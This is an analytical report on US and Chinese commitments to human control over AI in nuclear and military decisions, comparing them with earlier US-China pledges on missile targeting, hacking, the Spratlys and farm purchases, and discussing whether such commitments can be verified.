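The framework that accompanied Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum turned the 2022 promise into a rule by prohibiting any agency from using AI to take the human out of those actions.

Congress followed in December 2024 with Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out the president's nuclear decisions. Congress had been drafting the act since the spring, and the section's wording does not resemble the Lima sentence, but its passage about a month after Lima makes it the best candidate for an American rule that the summit produced. The section is narrower than the 2022 rule because it covers carrying out a decision but not the information behind it. The Arms Control Association's overview, last reviewed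 in July 2026, lists no provision on the subject from a later defense act.

The standing of the 2022 rule on keeping a human in the loop was briefly in doubt under Trump. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan a formal new Nuclear Posture Review and that the declaratory policy from Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. Declaratory policy is what a government says about when it would use nuclear weapons. Colby was referring to the 2018 review, which predates the 2022 rule.

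The administration removed most of the doubt two months later, when it said in its national report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The United States told the conference it had also held a voluntary side event to discuss the report.

| Text | What it says about nuclear use | Standing in December 2026 |
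|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions | The Pentagon now looks to the 2018 review, but the 2026 report repeats this rule |
| National security framework on AI, October 2024 | Agencies may not use AI to remove that human | Unclear |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a decision | A statement of policy in law, with no known repeal |
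| National report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" | Current policy |

The wording of the 2026 report suggests that the policy came from the 2022 review. It repeats the review's phrases about "informing and executing" and about starting or ending nuclear use, neither of which is in the Lima sentence. American conduct was therefore already settled before Lima, and it has survived a change of president. The other nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have made similar statements, including Russia, which told the same conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. The American rule would probably be the same today if Biden and Xi had never discussed the subject.

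### What the rule leaves room for

The American rule hasn't kept AI out of the nuclear forces. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for those forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it analyse large streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes this as a sign that AI is moving into nuclear operations faster than the rules for it.

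The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command with its wider command network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The network is meant to link sensors and commanders across the armed services, and it uses AI to sort and interpret the sensor data. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that integrating nuclear command, control and communications is one of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for the network.

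None of this contradicts the narrower Lima statement. Whether it fits the broader American rule depends on what the human at the "informing" stage does. If a program reduces thousands of sensor reports to a one-page warning, an officer who reads the page before passing it on is in the loop, but may have no time to look at the reports themselves. Kimball calls the danger "automation bias", the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment.

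Since 2012, the Pentagon has used "in the loop" for weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop an action that the system has begun. This distinction works reasonably well for a drone or a missile battery, but it doesn't cover what a person must do when the system produces an assessment instead of a strike. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

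Kimball, who directs the Association, proposes rules that would be easier to apply. Early-warning algorithms would stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and the military would not use AI-assisted software to pick nuclear targets. No published American rule contains either limit.

New guidance on nuclear use may matter more than any of the public texts. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning to revise its guidance to put more weight on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes. Colby said he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". Having to prepare more options and match each to a particular crisis would give planners more reason to let software generate and compare them. This is an inference, and neither Colby nor Correll is reported to have discussed AI in this context. The Pentagon must provide a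 report on the revised guidance before putting it into effect, but its public description of the changes may be too sparse to show outsiders what the American promise means in practice.

### What Beijing has published

China's main official text since Lima is a white paper on arms control from November 2025. On military AI, it says that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", to prevent unauthorised actions. This is broader than the Lima statement in that it also covers conventional weapons, but it doesn't define "relevant" or say what a human must do.

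China's general policy also predates the Lima summit. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference in Geneva, and the paper called for keeping AI weapons under human control.

The Arms Control Association's overview quotes national papers on nuclear use from the United States, Britain, France and Russia. For China it quotes only the Lima statement and the white paper's line about weapons in general. If that is the full record, the Lima statement Xi made with Biden is China's only specific promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it would have added something to Chinese policy on paper. There is no sign that China followed it with a domestic rule, which one might expect if the army had been told to change anything.

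Other Chinese statements relate indirectly to human control of weapons. The white paper also says that China is improving its "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. In April 2026 China submitted its own report to the NPT conference. China Daily reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, citing the report, said China would never use nuclear weapons first and kept its forces at the minimum its security required.

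Under a no-first-use policy, a Chinese leader's only nuclear decision should be whether to retaliate. Automation is most tempting for that decision, because the leader may have minutes to act or may already be dead. A faster response would leave a person less time to check a warning, but better sensors could also make false alarms rarer, so the modernisation doesn't by itself contradict the promise. It does make the lack of a definition of human control more important.

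The Swedish arms research institute SIPRI (2026) surveyed how China, India and the United States are bringing AI into their nuclear forces. Because official positions were unclear, it had to rely heavily on technical journals, media coverage and industry reports. It found that AI strengthens China's command, communications and surveillance. Such sources can show that engineers are interested in a technology or that a system exists, but not who has to approve the system's output before a missile launch.

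### The UN resolution that quoted Lima

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The preamble takes note of and quotes the affirmation that China and the United States made on 16 November 2024, and urges other countries to make similar declarations. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems.

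The United States voted against this resolution and China abstained. The Assembly voted on two related texts the same day, with these results:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Probably in favour |

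The vote totals come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which lists the countries that voted against the general resolution or abstained. China is in neither group. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, records China's abstention on nuclear command.

The United States voted against a demand for human control while repeating a promise broader than the one it had made in Lima. France explained the vote on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States after the committee vote that preceded the Assembly's. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three countries objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and restated their "long-standing commitment" to human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions.

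In 2025, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI in general, after backing a similar one in 2024, as Klare (2025) noted in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution mainly called for discussion, including a three-day meeting in 2026. Judging by this vote, the Trump administration seems to object to UN oversight of AI more than to the principle that humans should decide.

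China's reasons are harder to establish. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China among the countries that explained their votes on nuclear command and on autonomous weapons, but the list does not give those explanations. Beijing may have disliked the request that nuclear powers publish their policies, since it discloses less about its forces than Washington does.

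Even countries that supported the goal saw problems in the text. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained, citing the need to balance the risks of AI against its opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had weakened the draft to win over the nuclear powers, which it said "still elected to turn their back".

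The votes matter most because of a little-noticed paragraph urging nuclear powers that have not yet done so to publish policies stating that their command systems will not start a nuclear decision on their own. It also asks those countries to tell others, voluntarily and without harming national security, how they carry out those policies. That would have given each side a description of the other's procedures, though it would not have made the Lima statement verifiable. The United States has published a policy without explaining how it works, China has not published one on nuclear decisions, and neither supported the request for more disclosure.

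### The REAIM conferences

Both governments endorsed a general call for responsible military use of AI at the first Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conference, held in The Hague in 2023. At the Seoul conference in September 2024, the United States endorsed a document that included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not.

At the next conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome document, but neither the United States nor China did. Kimball said in July that American, Russian and Chinese support for the process was lacking.

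A Coruña was the first REAIM conference after the Lima statement, and China refused to endorse its document. This suggests that the statement did not make Beijing more willing to accept similar language from a wider group, although the conference covers many other subjects and China may have objected to something else. The United States had endorsed the previous document but refused this one, the opposite of what one would expect after the Lima statement. The change of administration explains this better than a change of mind about nuclear weapons, because the new administration was also voting against UN texts on AI and restated the nuclear rule three months later.

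### Autonomous weapons before and after Shenzhen

Bessent's claim about human involvement in major military actions is much harder to check against what the governments have done, because barely two weeks had passed by early December. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. So far, the evidence mostly shows what each government was doing before the meeting.

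#### American policy

A Pentagon directive from January 2023 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander could send out a weapon that finds and attacks targets of a certain type on its own, if senior officials had approved the system and the commander had judged its use appropriate. Such an attack would satisfy the loosest version of Bessent's rule, which requires a human to be involved in launching a major operation, so the United States could accept that version without changing anything if the directive still applies. The attack would conflict with the version that requires a human in every military decision a program makes.

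The administration refused to let Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, place any restrictions on the military's use of the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026.

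The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, a few days before Trump and Xi met.

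Anthropic asked for a written limit on autonomous weapons that a party outside the government would have had a reason to monitor. The administration rejected it, then described a similar limit, which nobody outside the government could enforce, as a major achievement. The dispute doesn't prove that the Pentagon intends to let machines start attacks, because a government can want an officer to make every important decision and still object to a supplier's veto over how it fights. If the Shenzhen understanding had changed policy, an early sign might be greater willingness to accept contract limits like the one Anthropic wanted, but no such change is known.

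That same week, from 16 to 21 November, parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets themselves. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also lists the United States as an opponent, along with Russia and Israel.

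The meeting ended the day after Bessent's interview. The United States could accept a principle with China and reject a treaty with more than a hundred countries without contradicting itself. Still, the Geneva conference decides by consensus, and a joint proposal from the two largest military powers would have changed the debate, but they are not known to have made one.

#### Chinese policy and purchases

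China is more open to rules in its diplomacy, and the Associated Press does not report activists blaming it for the result in Geneva. But it supports banning only weapons that meet its very narrow definition of an autonomous weapon, and it abstained on the 2025 UN resolution. At the first UN exchange on military AI, in Geneva in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Shen also used the word "responsible", which China had already endorsed in The Hague before accepting it in Lima.

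Purchases give a rough idea of the Chinese army's plans. In October 2025 a Reuters investigation of Chinese patents, research papers and tenders described efforts to buy robot dogs that scout in groups and to build drones that recognise and track targets with little human help. These plans predate the Shenzhen meeting, so they can't show that China broke an understanding reached there. They are also consistent with Xi's position that AI should remain under human control, because a drone that tracks a target by itself may still need an operator's permission to fire.

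A tender rarely shows who must approve an attack. It may specify a drone's range, its sensors and how many can fly together, but the rule on approval can be in the software settings or in a unit's orders. The same drone could wait for permission in peacetime and attack without it in a war, after a software update that no foreign government would see. American weapons are as hard to assess in this respect, although Congress, the courts and the press make more of the policy behind them public.

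## How earlier pledges between US and Chinese leaders were kept

Most of the AI statements are too recent, or cover conduct too well hidden, to show whether the two governments keep this kind of promise. Five older pledges with longer records make useful comparisons: not to target nuclear missiles at each other, not to steal trade secrets by hacking, not to militarize the Spratly Islands, to buy soybeans, and to buy other farm goods. Outsiders could check at least part of each pledge except the one on missiles, which most resembles the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

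### Missiles without targets, 1998

On 27 June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that neither country would target its strategic nuclear weapons at the other. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) lists the announcement under nonproliferation and security. Jiang said it showed the world that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. Clinton said the agreement "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental nuclear launch, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*.

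A long-range missile's guidance computer stores the coordinates of its target. To detarget the missile, a crew removes the coordinates or replaces them with a point in the open ocean. The United States had already detargeted missiles aimed at Russia, after Clinton made a similar agreement with Boris Yeltsin in January 1994. Detargeting may change where an accidentally launched missile lands, but it does not prevent the launch, contrary to what Clinton suggested. It hardly delays a deliberate attack, because crews keep the real targets on file and can reload them within minutes.

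Neither government could check what the other had done. Satellites cannot read a missile's guidance computer, and the two presidents arranged no inspections. Even an inspection would have shown only a missile's current target, which could be changed within hours. That spring, The Washington Times had reported a CIA estimate that 13 of China's 18 long-range missiles were aimed at American cities. No known later public estimate shows that the number fell to zero.

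The pledge not to target nuclear weapons at each other has outlasted the presidencies of both leaders who made it. In 2000 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China and the United States, declared that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at any state, and they repeated this in January 2022. Nobody has shown that either country broke the pledge, but compliance could not have been verified.

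### Hacking for commercial gain, 2015

On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Barack Obama announced a "common understanding" on hacking, according to the press conference transcript published by the American Presidency Project. The two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give their companies a competitive advantage. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reproduces the clauses from the White House fact sheet.

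The pledge covered only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage, so it did not prohibit ordinary spying. Chinese hackers who stole a jet engine design for the air force would not break the pledge, but they would if they stole it for a manufacturer. An accuser therefore had to show that an intrusion took place, that a government was behind it, and why the government wanted the material.

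The two sides set up a way to check part of the agreement. They promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious hacking, and a high-level dialogue was to meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well they answered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The two sides could use these reviews to check whether their police forces were cooperating, but not whether either government was stealing secrets.

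The threat of US penalties also backed the pledge. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers. Beside Xi in the Rose Garden, Obama asked "are words followed by actions?" and made clear he was prepared to use sanctions, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

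Private security companies produced much of the public evidence. Three weeks after the announcement, the American firm CrowdStrike said it had blocked intrusions by hackers linked to the Chinese government at several customers, seven of them technology or pharmaceutical companies. The first attempt came the day after the announcement. In June 2016 another firm, FireEye, published a longer record covering 72 groups it suspected of operating from China. These groups compromised about 60 networks in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

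But FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. It gave several causes, including Xi's reorganization of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. The pledge may therefore have confirmed a change already under way. Reuters reported that the sharpest drop came in the summer before Xi's visit, when the threat of sanctions was most immediate. If so, the pressure that produced the pledge may have reduced the hacking more than the pledge itself did.

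Security companies can count only the intrusions they detect, so a fall in the numbers could also mean that hackers had become more careful. John Carlin, then the Justice Department's top national security official, agreed that there were fewer attacks but described them as more focused. In February 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that private experts had found limited Chinese activity but had not verified that the state was behind it or that anyone had used the stolen data for commercial gain.

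American officials later accused China of breaking its 2015 pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that Chinese hacking had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers, and said the men had acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the conduct violated the pledge. Beijing denied the charges. The evidence suggests that China reduced this kind of hacking for a few years and then resumed some of it, but it does not show how much of the reduction was due to the pledge.

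### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands, 2015

At the same press conference, Xi said China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratlys, a group of islets and reefs in the South China Sea. China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim some or all of them. At the time, China was building artificial islands on seven of the reefs.

In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a CSIS project, published commercial satellite images showing large anti-aircraft guns and probable short-range defences against missiles at all seven Chinese outposts. The three largest each had a runway and hangars for 24 fighter aircraft. In May 2018 CNBC reported, citing people with knowledge of American intelligence, that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on those three. Admiral John Aquilino, the head of US forces in the region, said in March 2022 that China had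 fully militarized at least three of the islands.

China does not deny that it has put weapons there. The disagreement is about what Xi promised:

- The US State Department treats his sentence as a broken pledge. In September 2020 its spokesperson accused China of having pursued a reckless militarization of the islands despite what he said.
- Beijing says that the weapons are necessary for defence and that American naval patrols are what militarizes the area. Its foreign ministry had already said in April 2015, five months before Xi spoke, that the construction would partly serve military defence.
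- J. Stapleton Roy, a former American ambassador to Beijing, has argued that Xi made a reasonable offer and Obama missed the chance to build on it. The US Navy sent a destroyer close to one of the artificial islands a month later, and in Roy's account China militarized them in response.

The American interpretation is more natural, since most listeners would count hangars for 72 fighters as militarization. But Xi stated an intention without naming any weapons, and the two governments did not put his statement in an agreed text. Beijing could therefore deny a breach while accepting that the photographs were genuine.

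### Soybeans after Busan

China was slow to start buying soybeans toward the first target of 12 million metric tons by the end of 2025. In early December, Greer said China was about a third of the way to the target, according to Fortune (2025). The Department of Agriculture had confirmed 2.25 million tons, and in a November Farm Journal survey, 76 percent of agricultural economists expected China to miss the target.

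Bessent then changed the date to 28 February, which he called "the end of the season", although the marketing year for American soybeans runs to the end of August. Farm Policy News' *China Soybean Buying Deadline Now February, Bessent Says* includes both his remark and the White House's original wording. Farm Policy News also reported that China had bought about 8 million tons by the end of 2025.

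On 20 January, Bessent said Vice Premier He Lifeng had told him that the purchases were complete, and traders also put the total at about 12 million tons. Official US export data, which lag, showed just over 8 million tons as of 8 January, according to Transport Topics' *China’s Soy Purchases Hit 12 Million Tons to Meet US Pledge*. China had missed the published deadline by about two or three weeks but met the one Bessent had substituted. Two state companies, Sinograin and COFCO, made all the purchases, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China hits 12 million tonnes US soybean target pledged in trade truce* (2026). This suggests that Beijing ordered the purchases, since private buyers could get cheaper beans from Brazil.

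China's progress toward the 25 million tons due in 2026 depends on whether one counts arrivals or sales. Chinese customs recorded 11.06 million tons of American soybean arrivals from January to September, 34 percent less than a year earlier, according to Good (2026), in *US Soybean Shipments Rise as China Reports Higher Imports*. October arrivals were worth only $89.9 million, according to customs data in *Импорт Китаем соевых бобов в октябре просел более чем на треть* (2026), from the Russian news agency Prime. At the average price of the earlier months, that is about 0.2 million tons. So less than half of the 25 million tons had arrived by the end of October, and some of those beans were late deliveries toward the 2025 target.

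China's record looks better when measured by sales. *China Drives 80% Jump in U.S. Soybean Export Commitments* (Good, 2026) reports that by 12 November, Chinese buyers had committed to 17.2 million tons for the season that began in September, compared with 364,000 tons a year earlier. Including purchases from earlier in the year, China was nearing 25 million tons, Bloomberg reported in mid-November. The American government used sales, the more generous measure. It has concluded that China is keeping its soybean pledge, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026).

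That is a fair reading of the White House text, which says "purchase". However, buyers can cancel a sale before the ship leaves or switch to another supplier, and in late 2025 traders feared they would. Customs figures in the spring of 2027 will show how many of the autumn's purchases arrived.

### The $17 billion in other farm goods

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House announced that China would also buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028. This pledge is harder to judge than the soybean one because the White House described the 2026 amount as "prorated" without giving the fraction. If the period began when the White House published the pledge in mid-May, China would have to buy between $10 billion and $11 billion in 2026. If it begins only once the two countries have finalised their tariff cuts, China might have to buy almost nothing that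 year.

The range of goods isn't fixed either. Greer said the commitment covered "aggregate" farm products and could include further soybeans, according to Agri-Pulse. China could then meet part of the second pledge by buying more soybeans than it had promised under the first, and the two governments would have to agree on which soybean purchases counted toward each pledge.

The amount is large compared with recent trade. American farm exports to China fell 65.7 percent in 2025, to $8.4 billion, Reuters reported. If China met both pledges, farm trade would return to its pre-2025 level, according to CSIS's *Latest U.S.-China Agriculture Talks Expand Purchasing Pledges Beyond Soybeans*.

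Beijing has described a looser commitment. In July, commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said the two sides had set "guiding" targets (指导性目标) for expanding farm trade in both directions, and that companies would trade based on their needs and market conditions (闫, 2026, *外媒：中国买家购入8至10船美国大豆，12月起开始装运*). EconoTimes' *China Ties Expanded U.S. Farm Buying to Reciprocal Tariff Cuts* (2026) reported that by November the ministry had made larger purchases conditional on the tariff cuts. The White House had announced no such condition in May.

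Reuters analysed customs data and found that Chinese buying of American farm goods other than soybeans was heading for a seven-year low (Good, 2026, *China's US Soybean Buying Masks Broader Farm Trade Weakness*). But it said it was unclear whether China was in breach of its pledge, because the White House had not said when the count of purchases began. China renewed permits for hundreds of American beef plants in May, but high American prices and weak Chinese demand kept shipments low (Good, 2026, *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*).

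American officials have been less cautious than Reuters, concluding that China "has not lived up to its promises" on these other goods, the Financial Times reported. The Korea Times reported in *US urged Beijing to implement commitments of Busan trade deal, Treasury says* (2026) that Bessent and Greer pressed He Lifeng on 6 November to carry out the Busan commitments, and that the Treasury said further progress depended on concrete results. The officials' complaint about the low level of purchases is reasonable, but to show a breach they would first have to publish the start date and the amount due for 2026.

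### What made some pledges possible to judge

| Pledge | Number or date | Outside observers | Penalty in prospect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile targets, 1998 | None | None | None | Nobody can tell |
| Hacking, 2015 | None | Security companies | Sanctions and criminal charges | A decline, then US accusations |
| Spratlys, 2015 | None | Commercial satellites | None stated | Weapons installed, promise disputed |
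| Soybeans, 2025 | Both | Two sets of trade data, traders | Tariffs | First target met late, second close |
| Other farm goods, 2026 | An annual sum, but no start date | Two sets of trade data | Tariffs | Far behind, breach unclear |

Observers who worked for neither leader made the biggest difference. In every case but the missile pledge, they could collect and publish evidence without permission from the government they were watching, because they used satellites, their customers' computer networks or existing trade records.

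Numbers helped verification less than one might expect. The hacking pledge had none, yet the fall in intrusions was large enough to notice. The farm-goods pledge had a precise sum but lacked the date and list of products needed to make it meaningful. The Spratly pledge did not define militarization. If Xi had said that China would station no missiles or fighter aircraft on the islands, the same photographs would have shown whether China kept the pledge.

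A government can break a pledge even when the pledge includes a clear number. In a trade deal with the United States signed in January 2020, China committed to buying an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, with detailed targets. Because the targets were specific, the economist Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, could later calculate that China had bought 58 percent of the total it had promised and none of the extra $200 billion.

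Penalties affect whether a government keeps a promise more than they affect whether anyone can tell if it was kept. The steepest fall in hacking came after a threat of sanctions, and China made its soybean purchases under the threat of higher tariffs. The United States had set no penalty for militarizing the Spratlys, and China militarized them. These cases suggest that penalties work, but China also had far more at stake in the South China Sea than in the choice between American and Brazilian soybeans, so the same threat might have failed there.

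Shared interest can make a pledge look more successful than it is. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with agreements because the agreements ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. The missile pledge fits this description because China reportedly kept its warheads apart from its missiles at the time, so it gave up little by also removing the targets. Governments may well keep an agreement of this kind, but that is weak evidence of how either the US or China would treat a promise that required a sacrifice.

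Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these influences, especially since several of them changed together. The soybean pledge had numerical targets, observers and penalties, so its fairly good record could be due to any of them. The pledges also differ widely in subject, and a government that buys soybeans on time might still cheat on nuclear weapons. Four of the five mainly tested China's compliance, because the United States had promised no purchases, had no outposts in the Spratlys and said it did not steal trade secrets for its companies. Those four therefore show much less about whether the United States keeps its pledges.

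### Whether an uncheckable pledge is worth making

Supporters of such pledges argue that stating a principle in public makes it harder for a leader to abandon and gives others something to cite. Officials can then use it to open talks on firmer terms. The usual example is the human rights clauses of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet Union signed them expecting little trouble, but dissidents quoted them against their own governments for years.

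Critics answer that a pledge nobody can check gives false assurance, and that a government that keeps its word cannot prove it. A government that cheats gains if the other side takes fewer precautions, if voters think a danger has passed, or if leaders stop pressing for something stronger once they have an announcement to show.

The hacking pledge is the strongest support for the first argument. Within two months, China had agreed to similar language with Britain and then with the rest of the G20. Washington and Beijing held three rounds of their dialogue by the end of 2016, and in October 2017 the Trump administration and Beijing agreed to continue carrying out the 2015 consensus. When American prosecutors brought charges in 2018, they could accuse China of breaking its promise as well as American law. But outsiders could partly check whether this pledge was being kept, and its influence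 may have depended on that.

The 1998 missile pledge is the better test, and its record is mixed. All five nuclear powers adopted its principle within two years, whereas Trump and Xi are not known to have repeated the Lima statement together in their four meetings. But China broke off arms control talks in May 1999 after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, and in the 27 years since, the two countries have not agreed to any limit on their nuclear weapons.

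There is little sign that the pledges misled the people responsible for security. In 1999, a year after Clinton said the missile agreement would eliminate the prospect of an accidental launch, Congress made it national policy to deploy a defence against limited missile attacks, expressly including accidental ones. The US Navy did not rely on Xi's statement about the Spratlys either. The public seems to have been at greater risk of false assurance, because it heard Clinton's claim without learning how quickly a crew could retarget a missile.

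The Spratly case shows a harm that gets little weight in either argument. American officials now cite Xi's sentence as proof that he breaks his promises, while Beijing maintains that he never made the promise they describe. If he had said nothing, the two governments would still have quarrelled over the islands, but not over his honesty. A vague statement about AI could cause the same kind of dispute if one side later found a weapon that it believed the other had promised not to build.

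## How compliance could be checked

Promises about large physical things are easier to check than promises about decisions. Governments could already find most large data centers in satellite images and, if allowed in, count the chips inside, so they could at least begin to verify a limit on AI development. But the presidents' best-known statement on AI is about the decision to use nuclear weapons, and no known method would show a foreign government whether a human or an AI makes that decision.

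### Two command systems that look the same

Two countries could have the same missiles, radars and bunkers but decide to launch in different ways. In one, officers study the warning data, the president hears their doubts and decides, and crews carry out the order. In the other, a program analyzes the data and sends the launch order itself once it calculates that an attack is more than 95 percent likely. Only the second country would violate the Lima statement, which covers the decision to use the weapons.

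Satellite images would show the same silos and submarines whether a person or an AI system controlled launches, and infrared sensors would record the same heat from test launches. An intelligence agency might intercept coded messages from headquarters to the missile bases, but their length and timing wouldn't reveal whether a person ordered them. The two systems differ only in their software and staff instructions, and a government could switch between them without moving any missiles.

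Earlier arms control rarely faced this problem. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that each side could generally see the weapons that a treaty limited, whereas work on AI happens indoors. Even when weapons looked the same from outside, inspectors could sometimes tell them apart with instruments. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25, and inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. But no instrument can measure whether a person has authority over a launch.

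In 1985, the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a partly automated launch system that would let it retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. It kept the system out of public view for years, and the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch after sensors had detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. Even if the US government had known everything about Perimeter, it could have disagreed with the Soviet government about whether those officers amounted to human control.

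### Inspecting the software

If the difference is in the software, inspectors would have to examine it. Lin argues that this would not help much, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code actually running on it, and a determined government could disguise that code's purpose. He concludes that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

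Inspection would also expose secrets. A rival that read the code could learn which sensor readings set off a warning, how long an order takes to reach a submarine, and what happens when a communication link fails. It could then blind the system or fake an attack. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that would reassure one side also shows it where the other is vulnerable.

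A single inspection also wouldn't establish compliance for long. Mittelsteadt (2021) notes in *AI Verification* that a government could change a system's code as soon as the inspectors had left. It could keep an automatic launch mode on a disk in a safe and install it only in a crisis, when no inspectors would be around.

Mittelsteadt proposes partial answers, designed mainly for military drones. A government would open to inspectors only the parts of a system that AI must not control, which he calls "verification zones". On a drone, that would be the part that fires the weapon. Inspectors would trace where its commands come from. They must assume that AI could have sent any command that can arrive from a closed part of the system, but they can rule this out if commands can come only from a person's controls.

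Inspectors could detect later changes with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words in the King James Version become 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Inspectors could therefore keep a hash of the approved code instead of the code itself, and compare it with a new hash on their next visit.

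These methods would have serious gaps in nuclear command. A government could show inspectors one computer and connect another to the missiles. Mittelsteadt suggests a device that regularly computes the hash and broadcasts it, but few commanders would accept a foreign-approved transmitter inside their launch system. He also concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide into open and closed parts.

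In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are similarly doubtful about AI-enabled weapons in general, rating rules on such weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" extent today and to a "limited" extent after five years of serious effort.

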